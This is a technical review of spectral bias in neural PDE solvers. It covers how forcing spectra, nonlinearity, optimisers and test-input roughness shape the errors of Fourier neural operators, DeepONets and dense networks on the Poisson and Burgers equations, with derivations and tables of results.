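The vector $\Delta v_k$ is the model's error when the forcing is a pure sine wave with wavenumber $k$. It decays at rate $\sigma_k^2$, and $\kappa_k$ does not appear in that rate. The training inputs, not the equation, therefore determine the order in which the model learns the wavenumbers.

When the training forcings are smooth, with variance $k^{-4}$ in mode $k$, the linear Poisson model learns mode 10 at 1/10,000 the rate of mode 1. A wide ReLU network that trains only its output weights has the same rates in regression, but there they come from the network's kernel. The Poisson model learns all modes at the same rate when the training forcings have equal variance in every mode.

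The equation does affect how long a mode takes to reach a given *relative* accuracy. Suppose the forcing is white, so that every rate is 1, and each mode's gain starts 0.101 away from its correct value. The error in mode 1 falls to 1% of the correct gain at time 4.6. The error in mode 10 doesn't reach 1% until time 9.2, because that mode's correct gain is a hundred times smaller. Mode 10 therefore takes twice as long, compared with the factor of 10,000 that comes from smooth forcing.

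A different loss function can also make the rate depend on the equation. Physics-informed training penalises predictions for failing to satisfy the equation, so the loss contains derivatives of the prediction. These derivatives multiply each error by a power of its wavenumber, which gives high-frequency errors more weight and can speed up their decay. *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention* (2025) illustrates this for a network that represents a single solution of the Poisson equation. In the linear model, if the loss is $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\lVert AMf-f\rVert^2$ and $M$ multiplies each mode by its own gain, the error for mode $k$ decays at rate $\kappa_k^2\sigma_k^2$. For low modes $\kappa_k^2$ is about $\pi^4k^4$, so with a forcing spectrum of $k^{-4}$ the model learns all these modes at about the same rate. With white forcing it would learn mode 10 about 10,000 times faster than mode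 1.

### Five models, two kinds of forcing

Ainslie and colleagues trained five models on the ordinary squared error, each once with smooth forcing and once with white forcing:

- An ideal spectral operator has one trainable gain for each of the first 32 sine modes and outputs nothing above them.
- A linear FNO has three layers and 32 channels. It uses sine transforms and has no cut-off, so it keeps all 128 modes.
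- A nonlinear FNO is the same model with the activation GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, after each layer.
- A GELU dense network takes the 128 grid values directly and has depth 4 and width 512.
- A deep linear dense network has the same depth and width but no activation and no bias terms, so its layers multiply out to one matrix.

Every run lasted 12,000 steps with 512 newly drawn forcings per step, so no model could memorise a fixed training set.

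| Model | Smooth forcing | White forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal spectral operator | Exact up to mode 32 | Exact up to mode 32 |
| Linear FNO | Plateau | Still improving at the end |
| Nonlinear FNO | Plateau | Plateau |
| GELU dense | Plateau | Plateau |
| Deep linear dense | Plateau | Error at the level of rounding |

The deep linear network fits the theory well. Its loss fell to machine precision by about step 4,000 under white forcing, but it stalled under smooth forcing. The linear FNO also learned the operator under white forcing, apart from a small offset that is the same for every forcing. This offset comes from the bias terms and lies almost entirely in modes 125 and 127.

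Under smooth forcing, the final root-mean-square errors were $3.3\times10^{-5}$ for the nonlinear FNO, $3.6\times10^{-5}$ for the linear FNO, $4.2\times10^{-5}$ for the GELU dense network and $2.6\times10^{-4}$ for the deep linear network. Since mode 1 dominates the typical true solution, these are overall relative errors of roughly 0.4%, 0.4%, 0.5% and 2.9%. The first three models are good solvers by the usual score.

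The data spectrum does not fully explain the errors of the nonlinear models. Even with white forcing, which excites every mode equally, both models stopped improving while their errors were far above rounding error.

### Where the remaining error comes from

To find out why, Ainslie and colleagues extended the kernel calculation from regression to batches of functions. Let $e^\nu$ be the error of the predicted solution for forcing $\nu$, and $J_\nu$ the derivatives of that prediction with respect to the parameters. With $B$ forcings in a batch and $N$ grid points, the errors evolve as

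$$\frac{de^\nu}{dt}=-\frac{2}{BN}\sum_{\mu=1}^{B}J_\nu\,\Pi\,J_\mu^\top e^\mu .$$

The diagonal matrix $\Pi$ describes how the optimiser rescales the gradient, and for plain gradient descent it is the identity. The terms with $\mu\neq\nu$ exist because all forcings share the same parameters, so a step that corrects the prediction for one forcing also changes the predictions for the others. Stacking the errors of the whole batch into one vector gives a single large kernel, whose eigenvalues are the rates at which patterns of error decay.

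Coupling between samples can create slow patterns even when each sample on its own would be easy to fit. Take two forcings with one error value each and the kernel

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.99\\0.99&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If both predictions are too high by the same amount, the error decays at rate 1.99. If one is too high and the other equally too low, the rate is 0.01, because correcting one prediction makes the other worse by almost as much. Without the off-diagonal terms, both errors would decay at rate 1.

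The GELU dense network shows this effect at full scale. Under white forcing, about 60% of its final squared error lay in patterns that shrink by less than one part in 100,000 per step, so a run of 12,000 steps would remove at most 11% of such a pattern. When Ainslie and colleagues deleted the coupling terms from the kernel and repeated the calculation, none of the error lay in patterns that slow. For the nonlinear FNO, coupling explains only part of the slow error. They chose a rate so that about 90% of its squared error lay in patterns that shrink more slowly than that, and 52% still did after they removed the coupling.

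Across the five models, they trace slow learning to three sources:

- **The forcing spectrum.** Smooth forcing rarely excites high modes, and this slows linear and nonlinear models alike.
- **Nonlinearity.** In a nonlinear network, the coupling between samples can produce slow patterns even under white forcing.
- **A truncated representation.** The ideal spectral operator has no parameters for modes above 32, so the corresponding eigenvalues are zero and no amount of training helps.

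The evidence for the role of nonlinearity comes mainly from comparing two trained dense networks. They had the same size, data and optimiser, but only the one with GELU activations stalled under white forcing. That network also had bias terms, so the activations were not the only difference between the two. The kernel measurement is weaker evidence. Ainslie and colleagues computed the kernel at the end of training, and the error that remains after a long run will nearly always lie in patterns the network learns slowly, whatever the reason. They also removed the coupling only from the calculation, not from a training run.

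### What Adam changes

The linear derivation assumes gradient descent, but all five models were trained with Adam. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by $\sqrt{s_i}+\epsilon$, where $s_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient and $\epsilon$ is a constant, here $10^{-8}$. It therefore changes parameters with small gradients much more than gradient descent would.

This matters most for the ideal spectral operator, where each parameter controls one mode. Under smooth forcing, gradient descent would learn mode 32 about a million times more slowly than mode 1. With Adam, the operator learned all 32 gains exactly within 12,000 steps, most likely because the division cancelled the differences in forcing variance. This cancellation is harder in a dense network because each weight affects many modes, so rescaling individual weights cannot speed up one mode without affecting others.

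The cancellation also fades as the fit improves. By the end of training, the typical gradient was smaller than $\epsilon$ for 93.5% to 99.9% of the parameters in the GELU dense network and the nonlinear FNO. Adam then divides nearly all gradients by the same constant and behaves like gradient descent with a large step size, so the kernel again depends on the forcing spectrum.

### The flat error floor

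Ainslie and colleagues argue that dense networks don't fit the usual account of spectral bias, in which a model learns each wavenumber at its own rate and high wavenumbers slowly. They split the final error into sine modes and found that, past the first few modes, it was nearly the same size at every wavenumber. Further training reduced this error evenly across the spectrum.

The relative error still grew with wavenumber, because the true solution shrinks. Let $E_k$ be the root-mean-square error in mode $k$ of the output and $U_k$ the root-mean-square size of that mode in the true solution. The gap mode is the lowest mode at which the error is at least as large as the solution:

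$$k_{\mathrm{gap}}=\min\{k:E_k\ge U_k\}.$$

Under smooth forcing, the true amplitude $U_k$ of mode $k$ is roughly $1/(\pi^2k^4)$. With a flat error floor of $4.2\times10^{-5}$, the level of the GELU dense network, the relative error is about 26% in mode 5 and reaches 100% near mode 7. In mode 20 the error is about 65 times the true amplitude. Under white forcing $U_k$ falls only as $k^{-2}$, so with the same floor the relative error would not reach 100% until near mode 50. A plot of relative error would therefore make spectral bias look strong under smooth forcing and mild under white forcing, although the absolute error is identical.

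The floor is consistent with the linear theory, which predicts a separate rate for each mode of the *input*. Suppose the matrix $M$ starts with independent random entries. The initial error for a sine-wave forcing, $\Delta(0)v_k$, then contains a mix of all output modes. Training shrinks this error at rate $\sigma_k^2$ without changing its shape. After a while, the model handles low input modes correctly but not high ones, and the errors from the high ones are spread over all output wavenumbers. A linear dense model can therefore learn its input modes strictly from low to high and still leave a flat error spectrum in its outputs.

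The kernel measurements are consistent with this explanation. In the dense networks, the error patterns with a common decay rate looked like random mixtures of sine modes. They spread over about 43 modes, as a random direction on a 128-point grid does. All modes above the gap mode reached their final error level at nearly the same training step.

The usual account does describe the linear FNO under smooth forcing. Its layers multiply each sine mode separately, so each error pattern was a single sine mode, and the pattern's rate followed the forcing spectrum. The nonlinear FNO fell in between. Its error patterns covered up to about ten neighbouring modes, and its total error was almost flat. In both FNOs, some modes took up to ten times as many steps as others to reach their final error.

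*Iterative Refinement Neural Operators are Learned Fixed-Point Solvers* (2026) cites a spectral analysis by Qin and colleagues in which FNOs also favoured low frequencies, specifically the *dominant* (highest-energy) ones. From the Poisson results, we would expect this architecture to favour whichever frequencies carry the most energy.

*Learning Turbulent Flows with Generative Models* (2025) makes a more general mathematical argument that neural operators of any architecture learn mainly low wavenumbers early in training. The argument depends on the assumption that, at the start of training, changing the model's parameters affects its output less at higher frequencies. Models that satisfy this assumption will show the bias, but the assumption is close to the conclusion. Ainslie and colleagues found no such preference for low frequencies in the dense networks from the Poisson study, but they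 measured it late in training, and the assumption concerns the start.

### Does a better optimiser remove the bias?

In *Spectral bias in physics-informed and operator learning*, Khodakarami, Oommen and colleagues (2026) agree that models learn low frequencies before high ones, but attribute this order mainly to the optimiser. In their analysis, as in the regression theory, gradient descent reduces each pattern of error at a rate proportional to its kernel eigenvalue. A second-order method also uses the curvature of the loss by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. In a linearised network that can represent the target, this cancels the eigenvalues, so all frequencies converge at the same rate.

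The two theories are compatible here. In the linear Poisson model the matrix of second derivatives is built from $\Sigma$, so a second-order step turns $d\Delta/dt=-\Delta\Sigma$ into

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=-\Delta\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}=-\Delta .$$

Smooth training inputs lead a model to learn low frequencies before high ones only if the optimiser makes it learn higher-variance frequencies faster. If the optimiser cancels the effect of variance on learning speed, the forcing spectrum does not affect the order.

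The best evidence for this comes from networks that each represent a single solution. For a wave described by the Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation, Khodakarami and colleagues trained a physics-informed tanh network to a relative error of 25% with Adam and 0.07% with SOAP, an optimiser that approximates some of the loss's curvature. A fuller second-order method, SS-Broyden, brought the error below 0.0001%. The researchers could not make second-order methods such as SS-Broyden work for neural operators, which are usually much larger and train on small batches in lower numerical precision.

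They therefore compared only Adam and SOAP for neural operators, with mixed results. One task was to predict how the roof of a six-storey building moves during an earthquake. This task is useful to compare with the Poisson problem because the building model is linear and the ground motion fully determines the response. The training set had 100 earthquake records of 4,000 time steps each. Besides DeepONet and FNO, they tested DeepOKAN (a DeepONet with trainable activation functions) and the convolutional neural operator (CNO).

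| Model | Roof movement error, Adam | Roof movement error, SOAP | Spectrum error, Adam | Spectrum error, SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepONet with sine activations | 0.0015 | 0.0008 | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| DeepOKAN | Did not converge | 0.0022 | Did not converge | 0.123 |
| FNO | 0.0037 | 0.0038 | 0.146 | 0.149 |
| CNO | 0.0126 | 0.0133 | 0.118 | 0.132 |

SOAP halved the DeepONet's error and was the only optimiser with which DeepOKAN converged. But the spectrum error, which compares energies on a logarithmic scale, was higher with SOAP than with Adam in all three models that converged with both. So on this task SOAP made training more reliable but did not recover fine detail more accurately. *Muon with Spectral Guidance* (2026) reports that a DeepONet trained on Burgers' equation ended with a lower error using the paper's new optimiser, SpecMuon, than using Adam, AdamW or Muon. However, we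 cannot tell from a single overall error which wavenumbers improved.

Khodakarami and colleagues' other neural-operator task was to reconstruct sharp images of a supersonic air jet from copies with one eighth of the resolution in each direction. After ordinary training, all four architectures produced images with too little energy at high wavenumbers. The researchers compared two optimizers on DeepONet and CNO, and SOAP preserved more high-wavenumber energy than Adam in both.

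The jet models' outputs had too little energy at high wavenumbers, whereas the outputs on the Poisson equation had too much. The error on the Poisson equation has a flat floor, so the output's energy stays at that floor while the true solution's energy keeps falling.

The difference probably lies in the tasks. A low-resolution image does not determine the missing detail, so many sharp images are compatible with it. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of these images, which is smoother than any one of them. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore lose high-wavenumber energy without spectral bias. Another result from Khodakarami and colleagues supports this explanation. When they added a loss term that rewards the correct energy spectrum, the FNO learned how much fine detail to add but not where to put it. Its spectrum error fell from 0.087 to 0.026,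 while its error in the image itself rose slightly, from 0.052 to 0.056.

The jet and earthquake results don't settle the dispute over learning order, because they describe the spectra of finished models, and a finished model can have a poor high-frequency spectrum without having learned the frequencies in order. The conflict with Ainslie and colleagues is therefore mostly about explanation. Both groups find that the optimiser, architecture and data determine the rates, but they disagree on whether a large relative error at high wavenumbers is evidence that the model learns those wavenumbers slowly. The dense networks on the Poisson problem are a clear counterexample to that inference.

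### Nonlinear equations

The Poisson study is easy to analyse theoretically because it has one space dimension and a linear target, and its forcing covariance and equation share the same sine modes. In a nonlinear equation, a single input mode can affect many output modes, and the correct output can respond sharply to small changes in the input. The Poisson study could not test for a bias against high response frequencies because its target is linear.

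Heinlein and Taraz (2026), in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, looked for that bias in DeepONets. They mainly studied the KdV equation, with starting states made of five sine waves, and replaced the trunk network with a fixed set of output patterns, the singular vectors of the training solutions. The branch network then only had to predict the coefficient of each pattern. If $\varsigma_i$ is the singular value of pattern $i$, which measures its strength in the training solutions, and $L_i$ is the squared error in its coefficient, the part of the loss that training can reduce is proportional to

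$$\sum_i\varsigma_i^2L_i .$$

Strong patterns therefore dominate the gradient. Gradient descent made significant progress on only about the first 10 patterns, and Adam on about 30.

In this design the equation affects the learning order because the weights depend on the solutions as well as the inputs. For the Poisson problem with white forcing, the weights would be proportional to $1/\kappa_k^2$, or about $k^{-4}$. Gradient descent on a linear branch network would then learn mode 10 about 10,000 times more slowly than mode 1, even though the forcing is equally strong in both. Ainslie and colleagues' conclusion that the equation has no effect on the order holds for a model that is a single matrix, but scaling the outputs is enough to change it.

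Heinlein and Taraz then tested the effect of response frequency, or how fast each pattern's coefficient varies with the input, separately, using synthetic data with nearly equal weights. They made the frequency increase from the first pattern to the last, then reversed the order. In both cases the network learned the slowly varying coefficients better. When they gave the first pattern 55 times the weight of the fifth, the network eventually learned the rapidly varying coefficients of the first patterns as well. The branch network therefore shows spectral bias in the regression sense, but a large enough weight can overcome it.

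The evidence from real equations is weaker. For KdV and Burgers' equations, coefficients with higher estimated response frequencies had larger errors. For the advection–diffusion equation, which is linear, the estimated frequencies hardly varied and the errors showed no such trend. The frequency estimates are rough because we have no reliable way to measure the frequency of a function of many variables from scattered samples. In the first two problems, patterns with high frequencies also tended to have small singular values, so we can't tell from the correlation how much each contributed to the error.

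A finite training set adds the problem of overfitting, which the Poisson study avoided by drawing new forcings at every step. Heinlein and Taraz changed the loss so that gradient descent gave all patterns equal weight. The training error then fell for every pattern, including the weakest, but on test inputs the predicted coefficients of the weak patterns were hardly more accurate than predicting zero.

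## Why can a low training error hide errors on rougher inputs?

A training loss averages a model's errors over the training inputs, so a mode with little energy in those inputs contributes little to the loss. The model can be badly wrong on such a mode and still have a tiny training loss. Rougher test inputs have more energy in that mode, so the error then raises the test loss. For linear maps, a short formula describes this effect exactly.

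### The same gain errors with different weights

Suppose the true operator multiplies mode $k$ by a gain $g_k^*$ and the trained model multiplies it by $g_k$. The gain error is $\delta_k=g_k-g_k^*$. An input with coefficient $a_k$ in mode $k$ then produces an output error of $\delta_ka_k$ in that mode. The modes are perpendicular, so their squared errors add. If the training inputs have mean zero and variance $\sigma_k^2$ in mode $k$, the expected squared error is

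$$E_{\text{train}}=\sum_k\sigma_k^2\,\delta_k^2 .$$

Ainslie and colleagues write their training loss this way, apart from a factor of one half. For test inputs with variance $\tilde\sigma_k^2$, the same model has the expected squared error

$$E_{\text{test}}=\sum_k\tilde\sigma_k^2\,\delta_k^2 .$$

The two sums differ only in their weights. The gain errors are the same because testing does not change the model. *Convergence Rates for Learning Linear Operators from Noisy Data* (de Hoop, Kovachki and colleagues, 2021) uses the same sum to measure test error. The inputs need not be Gaussian, and their coefficients may be correlated, since only the average of each $a_k^2$ matters.

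If the model mixes modes, as a dense linear network does, the squared norm of its whole output error for mode $k$, $\lVert\Delta v_k\rVert^2$, replaces $\delta_k^2$ in the sum. The sum otherwise keeps the same form as long as the coefficients of the test inputs are uncorrelated.

Kernel regression has a similar property. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021) gives a formula in which the error depends linearly on the test distribution, through a single matrix of averages over the test inputs. The rest of the formula depends on the target and the training distribution. Reweighting the test inputs can therefore lower the error as well as raise it. For uniformly distributed training data, the paper gives test distributions on which a model does better than on its training distribution.

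### A worked example

Take 100 modes and let the correct gain be $k^{-2}$, as in the Poisson equation without the constant factor $1/\pi^2$. The training inputs are smooth, with variance $k^{-4}$ in mode $k$. The model has one trainable gain per mode, and all gains start at zero. Under gradient flow on the squared error, each gain error decays at a rate equal to the mode's training variance, so after time $t=1000$

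$$\delta_k=-k^{-2}\,e^{-1000/k^4}.$$

The exponential is the fraction of the correct gain that is still missing. It is four millionths for mode 3, 20% for mode 5, 66% for mode 7 and 90% for mode 10. Dividing the expected squared error by the expected squared size of the true output gives

$$(\text{relative error})^2=\frac{\sum_k\tilde\sigma_k^2\,k^{-4}\,e^{-2000/k^4}}{\sum_k\tilde\sigma_k^2\,k^{-4}} .$$

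- **Smooth tests**, with variance $k^{-4}$: the upper sum is $3.84\times10^{-7}$ and the lower one 1.0041, so the relative error is 0.062%.
- **White tests**, with equal variance in every mode: the sums are 0.001024 and 1.0823, so the relative error is 3.08%.

The error is 50 times larger on the white inputs than on the smooth ones because the model has not learned most of the operator. Overfitting is not the cause, since the model does equally well on new smooth inputs and on the training inputs. The training loss has fallen by a factor of 2.6 million, but 91 of the 100 gains are missing more than 90% of their correct value. Those 91 modes made up only 2 parts in 100 million of the loss at the start, so learning them perfectly would hardly have changed it.

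| Modes | Share of correct gain still missing | Share of squared error, smooth tests | Share of squared error, white tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | At most 2% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 5 to 9 | 20% to 86% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| 10 to 100 | 90% to almost 100% | 4.5% | 34.1% |

How much does the final loss tell us about each gain? No single term can exceed the whole sum, so

$$|\delta_k|\le\frac{\sqrt{E_{\text{train}}}}{\sigma_k}\approx0.00062\,k^2 .$$

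A training loss this low limits the error in the mode 1 gain to 0.06% of the correct value. For mode 10, it allows an error of 0.062, six times the correct gain of 0.01. From mode 7 upwards, a loss this low is compatible with a gain of zero. A test on new smooth inputs weights the modes in the same way, so it can miss the same errors.

Longer training lowers both errors but increases the ratio between them. After 16 times as much training, the relative error is 0.0055% on smooth tests and 1.09% on white ones, a ratio of about 200. The number of well-learned modes has only doubled, and the remaining modes have much less weight in the smooth tests than in the white ones.

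Measuring the error separately for each mode would reveal the problem without any rough inputs. In this model, the relative error in mode $k$ is $e^{-1000/k^4}$ for any test spectrum, because the input variance cancels. It does not cancel for the dense networks in the Poisson study, where errors from one input mode spread over all output modes.

### Why smoothing equations mask the fault

A relative error of 3% is good enough for many purposes, even though the model has learned fewer than a tenth of its gains. The error is small because the Poisson equation damps high modes, so the missing gains contribute little to it. If the target is instead the identity map, which returns its input unchanged, and the training inputs and training time stay the same, then the learning rates and the missing fraction of each gain also stay the same. But the relative error on white-noise test inputs is 96%.

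In this example, the relative error depends only on how the true output's energy is distributed among the modes. The identity on smooth test inputs and the Poisson equation on white test inputs both give an output spectrum of $k^{-4}$, so they have the same error, 3.08%.

| Target | Correct gain | Smooth tests | White tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson solution | $k^{-2}$ | 0.062% | 3.1% |
| Slope of the Poisson solution | $k^{-1}$ | 0.41% | 28% |
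| Identity | $1$ | 3.1% | 96% |
| Second derivative | $k^2$ | 96% | Almost 100% |

The second row matters to anyone who uses a learned solver to compute a flux or a stress, because both depend on slopes. The same model, with a 3% error in the solution, gets the slopes wrong by 28% on white inputs. In the last row, the error is already obvious on smooth tests, because the second derivative amplifies the modes that the training inputs lack.

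*Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* sorts equations in a similar way. Elliptic equations, such as Poisson's, and diffusion-dominated equations damp high modes on their own, so a model that misses those modes can still be useful. Diffusion can hide the model's errors in high modes even on white inputs. If it halves mode 1 over some period, it multiplies mode $k$ by $2^{-k^2}$ over the same period, which is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ for mode 5.

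Transport has no such effect, because moving a profile without changing its shape leaves the amplitude of every mode unchanged. Waves also keep their high modes. Xie and Luo (2026) found in *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators* that an FNO with low in-distribution error on a wave equation failed on frequencies absent from training. In turbulence, the nonlinear terms keep producing new fine structure, so errors at high wavenumbers do not die out.

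The choice of score can also hide errors. *Predictivity and Utility* gives the example of learned weather models, which train on a reconstruction of past weather with a resolution of 25 km. Root-mean-square error gives most weight to large-scale patterns, so a forecast with no structure at the scale of individual storm systems would still score very well.

Limited and noisy data have an effect similar to stopping training early, as in the worked example. de Hoop and colleagues estimated the gains of three operators from $N$ noisy examples, with a training variance that falls as $k^{-9}$. In theory, the squared relative error falls as $N^{-r}$, and simulations matched the predicted exponents $r$ to within 0.02.

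| Operator | $r$, tests like the training inputs | $r$, rougher tests ($k^{-8}$) | Growth of the squared-error ratio when $N$ rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second derivative | 0.800 | 0.600 | 4.0 times |
| Identity | 0.889 | 0.778 | 2.2 times |
| Inverse of the second derivative | 0.923 | 0.846 | 1.7 times |

The last column follows from the difference between the two exponents. More data reduce every error, but reduce it least on rough inputs, and the gap grows fastest for the operator that amplifies high modes. On smoother test inputs, whose variance is $k^{-10.5}$, all three exponents rise to 1. De Hoop and colleagues warn that reporting errors only on test data as smooth as the training data may be misleading.

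### In-band and out-of-band shift

In the worked example, every mode has some energy in training, although the high modes have extremely little. Other sampling rules leave out all modes above a certain wavenumber. Dong and Cheng use such a rule, which lets them distinguish two kinds of shift. An in-band shift redistributes energy among modes that were present in training. An out-of-band shift adds energy in modes that were absent, which they call the tail.

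Their problem is the Poisson equation on a periodic square. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the negative Laplacian and $f_i$ the coefficients of one forcing $f$. The correct gain is $1/\lambda_i$, and the model's gain is $h(\lambda_i)$, where the learned function $h$ is a polynomial of degree 40. Dong and Cheng measure the error in the energy norm, which is the size of the error's slope, and obtain the exact identity

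$$\lVert\nabla(u-\hat u)\rVert^2=\sum_i\lambda_i\left(\frac1{\lambda_i}-h(\lambda_i)\right)^2|f_i|^2 .$$

This is again a sum of squared gain errors weighted by the input, but it holds for each forcing, not just on average. The extra factor $\lambda_i$ comes from taking the slope and gives high modes more weight.

To separate the two kinds of shift, they cut the sum at the edge of the training band, $\Lambda$. Write $f_{\text{in}}$ for the part of the forcing inside the band and $f_{\text{out}}$ for the tail. Then

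$$\lVert\nabla(u-\hat u)\rVert\le\varepsilon_{\sup}\lVert f_{\text{in}}\rVert+S_{\text{out}}\lVert f_{\text{out}}\rVert ,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\sup}$ is the largest value of $\sqrt\lambda\,|h(\lambda)-1/\lambda|$ inside the band and $S_{\text{out}}$ the largest value above it. Training affects $\varepsilon_{\sup}$ directly. It affects $S_{\text{out}}$ only through the shape of the polynomial, because no training forcing has energy up there. For a smooth forcing this matters little, since the tail is small. If $h$ were zero above the band, the model would miss the whole contribution of each tail mode to the solution, and a wrong non-zero gain can do even worse.

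*One Operator to Rule Them All* (2026) tested a trained neural solver on boundary data with higher frequencies than its training data. The boundary functions used in training contained Fourier modes up to 6. The tests raised this limit in steps to 12, with everything else unchanged, and the error rose at every step.

Dong and Cheng propose three diagnostics for the in-band part:

- $\varepsilon_{\sup}$, defined above, describes the worst mismatch anywhere in the band.
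- $\varepsilon_{\text{rms}}$ is the root-mean-square mismatch, with every mode in the band counting equally.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{eff}}(f)$ weights the squared mismatch of each mode by the energy of the forcing:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{eff}}(f)^2=\frac{\sum_{\lambda_i\le\Lambda}\lambda_i\,(h(\lambda_i)-1/\lambda_i)^2\,|f_i|^2}{\sum_{\lambda_i\le\Lambda}|f_i|^2} .$$

The predicted error is $\varepsilon_{\text{eff}}(f)\lVert f_{\text{in}}\rVert$. Only $\varepsilon_{\text{eff}}$ responds to an in-band shift, because the other two are fixed numbers for a given model.

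### Four experiments on the Poisson equation

All four experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 points, training forcings with wavenumbers up to 12, and 4,000 training steps.

Experiment A tested the model on forcings like those in training. The mean energy error was $5.45\times10^{-5}$, with $\varepsilon_{\sup}=0.158$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{rms}}=0.024$. The correlation between actual and predicted error was 0.980 for both diagnostics, necessarily the same because each prediction is a constant times the size of the forcing. It therefore shows only that larger forcings had larger errors, as expected from a linear model.

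Experiment B added energy at wavenumbers up to 28. The two diagnostics were 0.158 and 0.024, almost the same as in experiment A, so neither indicated a problem. The error had a correlation of 0.314 with the in-band prediction and 0.940 with the size of the tail. Adding the in-band term to the tail barely improved the correlation. This is good evidence that the tail caused most of the variation in error. The results for this experiment don't include a mean error, so they don't show how much the error grew.

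Experiment C kept all test forcings inside the band but varied how their energy was distributed. One test set spread its energy over the whole band, as in training, another concentrated it at wavenumbers up to 4, and a third at wavenumbers from 8 to 12.

| Test forcings | Mean energy error | Mean size of forcing | Mean $\varepsilon_{\text{eff}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like training | 0.0405 | 0.229 | 0.177 |
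| Low wavenumbers | 0.0052 | 0.075 | 0.069 |
| High wavenumbers | 0.0326 | 0.168 | 0.194 |

The high-wavenumber set had the largest error per unit of forcing, which is what the diagnostic $\varepsilon_{\text{eff}}$ measures. It did not have the largest absolute error, because its forcings were about a quarter smaller than the training-like ones. Absolute error can therefore make a model look accurate at high wavenumbers only because the inputs are weaker.

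Without a tail, the error equals $\varepsilon_{\text{eff}}(f)\lVert f\rVert$ by definition, so the correlation of 1.000 between them in all three sets confirms only that the calculation is right. It doesn't show that the diagnostic can predict something uncertain.

Dong and Cheng give no relative errors, but their numbers allow a rough estimate. The reported eigenvalues fit a square of side 1, where a forcing of size 1 at wavenumber $k$ produces a solution whose slope has size $1/(2\pi k)$. For wavenumbers of 8 or more this is at most 0.020, so an error of 0.194 is about ten times the true slope. Even on the training-like set, the error was larger than the true slope, and a model that always returned zero would have done better. The solver in Experiment A was also inaccurate, since an $\varepsilon_{\sup}$ of 0.158 means that somewhere in the band the gain was wrong by at least 99% of its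 correct value. The experiments are therefore a useful check of the error formula, but they don't demonstrate it on an accurate solver.

Experiment D combined the two kinds of shift.

| Energy inside the band | Mean error without added tail | Mean error with added tail |
|---|---|---|
| Like training | $5.39\times10^{-5}$ | $5.80\times10^{-5}$ |
| Low wavenumbers | $5.56\times10^{-5}$ | $5.70\times10^{-5}$ |
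| High wavenumbers | $0.77\times10^{-5}$ | $1.28\times10^{-5}$ |

A predictor that combined the in-band term with the tail correlated with the error at between 0.921 and 0.999 across the six sets. The tail raised the mean error by 66% in the high-wavenumber set but by only 8% and 3% in the others. These increases are small partly because the Poisson equation damps the tail. The high-wavenumber forcings had the smallest absolute errors here, whereas the low-wavenumber forcings did in experiment C.

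Dong and Cheng also tried the spectral centroid, the average wavenumber of the forcing, weighted by energy. Its correlation with the error was close to zero, between −0.100 and 0.016 in the three sets without an added tail. They conclude that the energy's location in the spectrum is not enough to predict the error. But this test is biased against the centroid, because doubling a forcing doubles the absolute error and leaves the centroid unchanged. Comparing the centroid with the error per unit of forcing would have been more informative.

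The method also requires knowing the eigenfunctions and the correct gain of every mode. In this problem, anyone who can compute $\varepsilon_{\text{eff}}$ can also solve the equation exactly by dividing each coefficient of the forcing by $\lambda_i$. A diagnostic would be more useful for an equation that can't be solved this way, and Dong and Cheng list other boundary conditions and variable geometries as future work. Their model class can also only multiply each mode by a gain. A standard FNO or DeepONet can mix modes, and its error then can't be written as such a simple sum.

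For nonlinear equations, a model may handle each of two modes correctly on its own and still fail when both are present. Burgers' equation, for example, multiplies the state by its own slope, so modes with wavenumbers 5 and 8 also produce modes with wavenumbers 3 and 13.

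## How much accuracy is lost when test inputs are rougher or fluctuate more strongly?

For nonlinear equations, the test error can't be calculated as a weighted sum of gain errors, so researchers have to measure it. In *Two-Step MV-DeepONet*, Nie, Wang and Liu (2026) trained two versions of DeepONet on Burgers' equation with starting states from one random field, then tested them at 18 settings of that field. The errors reached 294% for one model and 69% for the other. Much of the increase in error probably comes from the size of the test inputs, which changed along with their roughness.

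### Burgers' equation at 18 settings

Both models predict a solution and its uncertainty. Prob-DeepONet trains its branch and trunk networks jointly and predicts a mean and a variance at every output point. The two-step MV-DeepONet first learns output patterns from the training solutions, makes them orthogonal and freezes them. Its branch network then learns only the coefficients of these patterns.

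The 1,000 training states had covariance $25^2(-\Delta+\tau^2)^{-2}$ with $\tau=25$, on a periodic interval of length 1. Only $\tau$ changed in the tests. In the table, input size is the standard deviation of the starting state relative to training, calculated from the covariance.

| $\tau$ | Input size | Prob-DeepONet error | Two-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.6 | 27.8% | 37.3% |
| 8 | 5.5 | 17.2% | 23.5% |
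| 12 | 3.0 | 15.3% | 13.5% |
| 16 | 2.0 | 18.6% | 12.2% |
| 20 | 1.4 | 19.8% | 12.4% |
| 25 (training) | 1 | 20.1% | 13.0% |
| 32 | 0.69 | 21.1% | 14.0% |
| 40 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 15.5% |
| 50 | 0.35 | 23.8% | 17.7% |
| 64 | 0.24 | 26.3% | 20.4% |
| 80 | 0.17 | 32.7% | 22.9% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 39.9% | 25.5% |
| 128 | 0.086 | 45.4% | 28.8% |
| 160 | 0.062 | 54.6% | 32.3% |
| 200 | 0.044 | 75.0% | 36.9% |
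| 256 | 0.031 | 121.5% | 44.2% |
| 320 | 0.022 | 190.6% | 54.0% |
| 400 | 0.016 | 293.9% | 68.9% |

A model that always returned zero would score 100%, so Prob-DeepONet was worse than useless from $\tau=256$ upwards.

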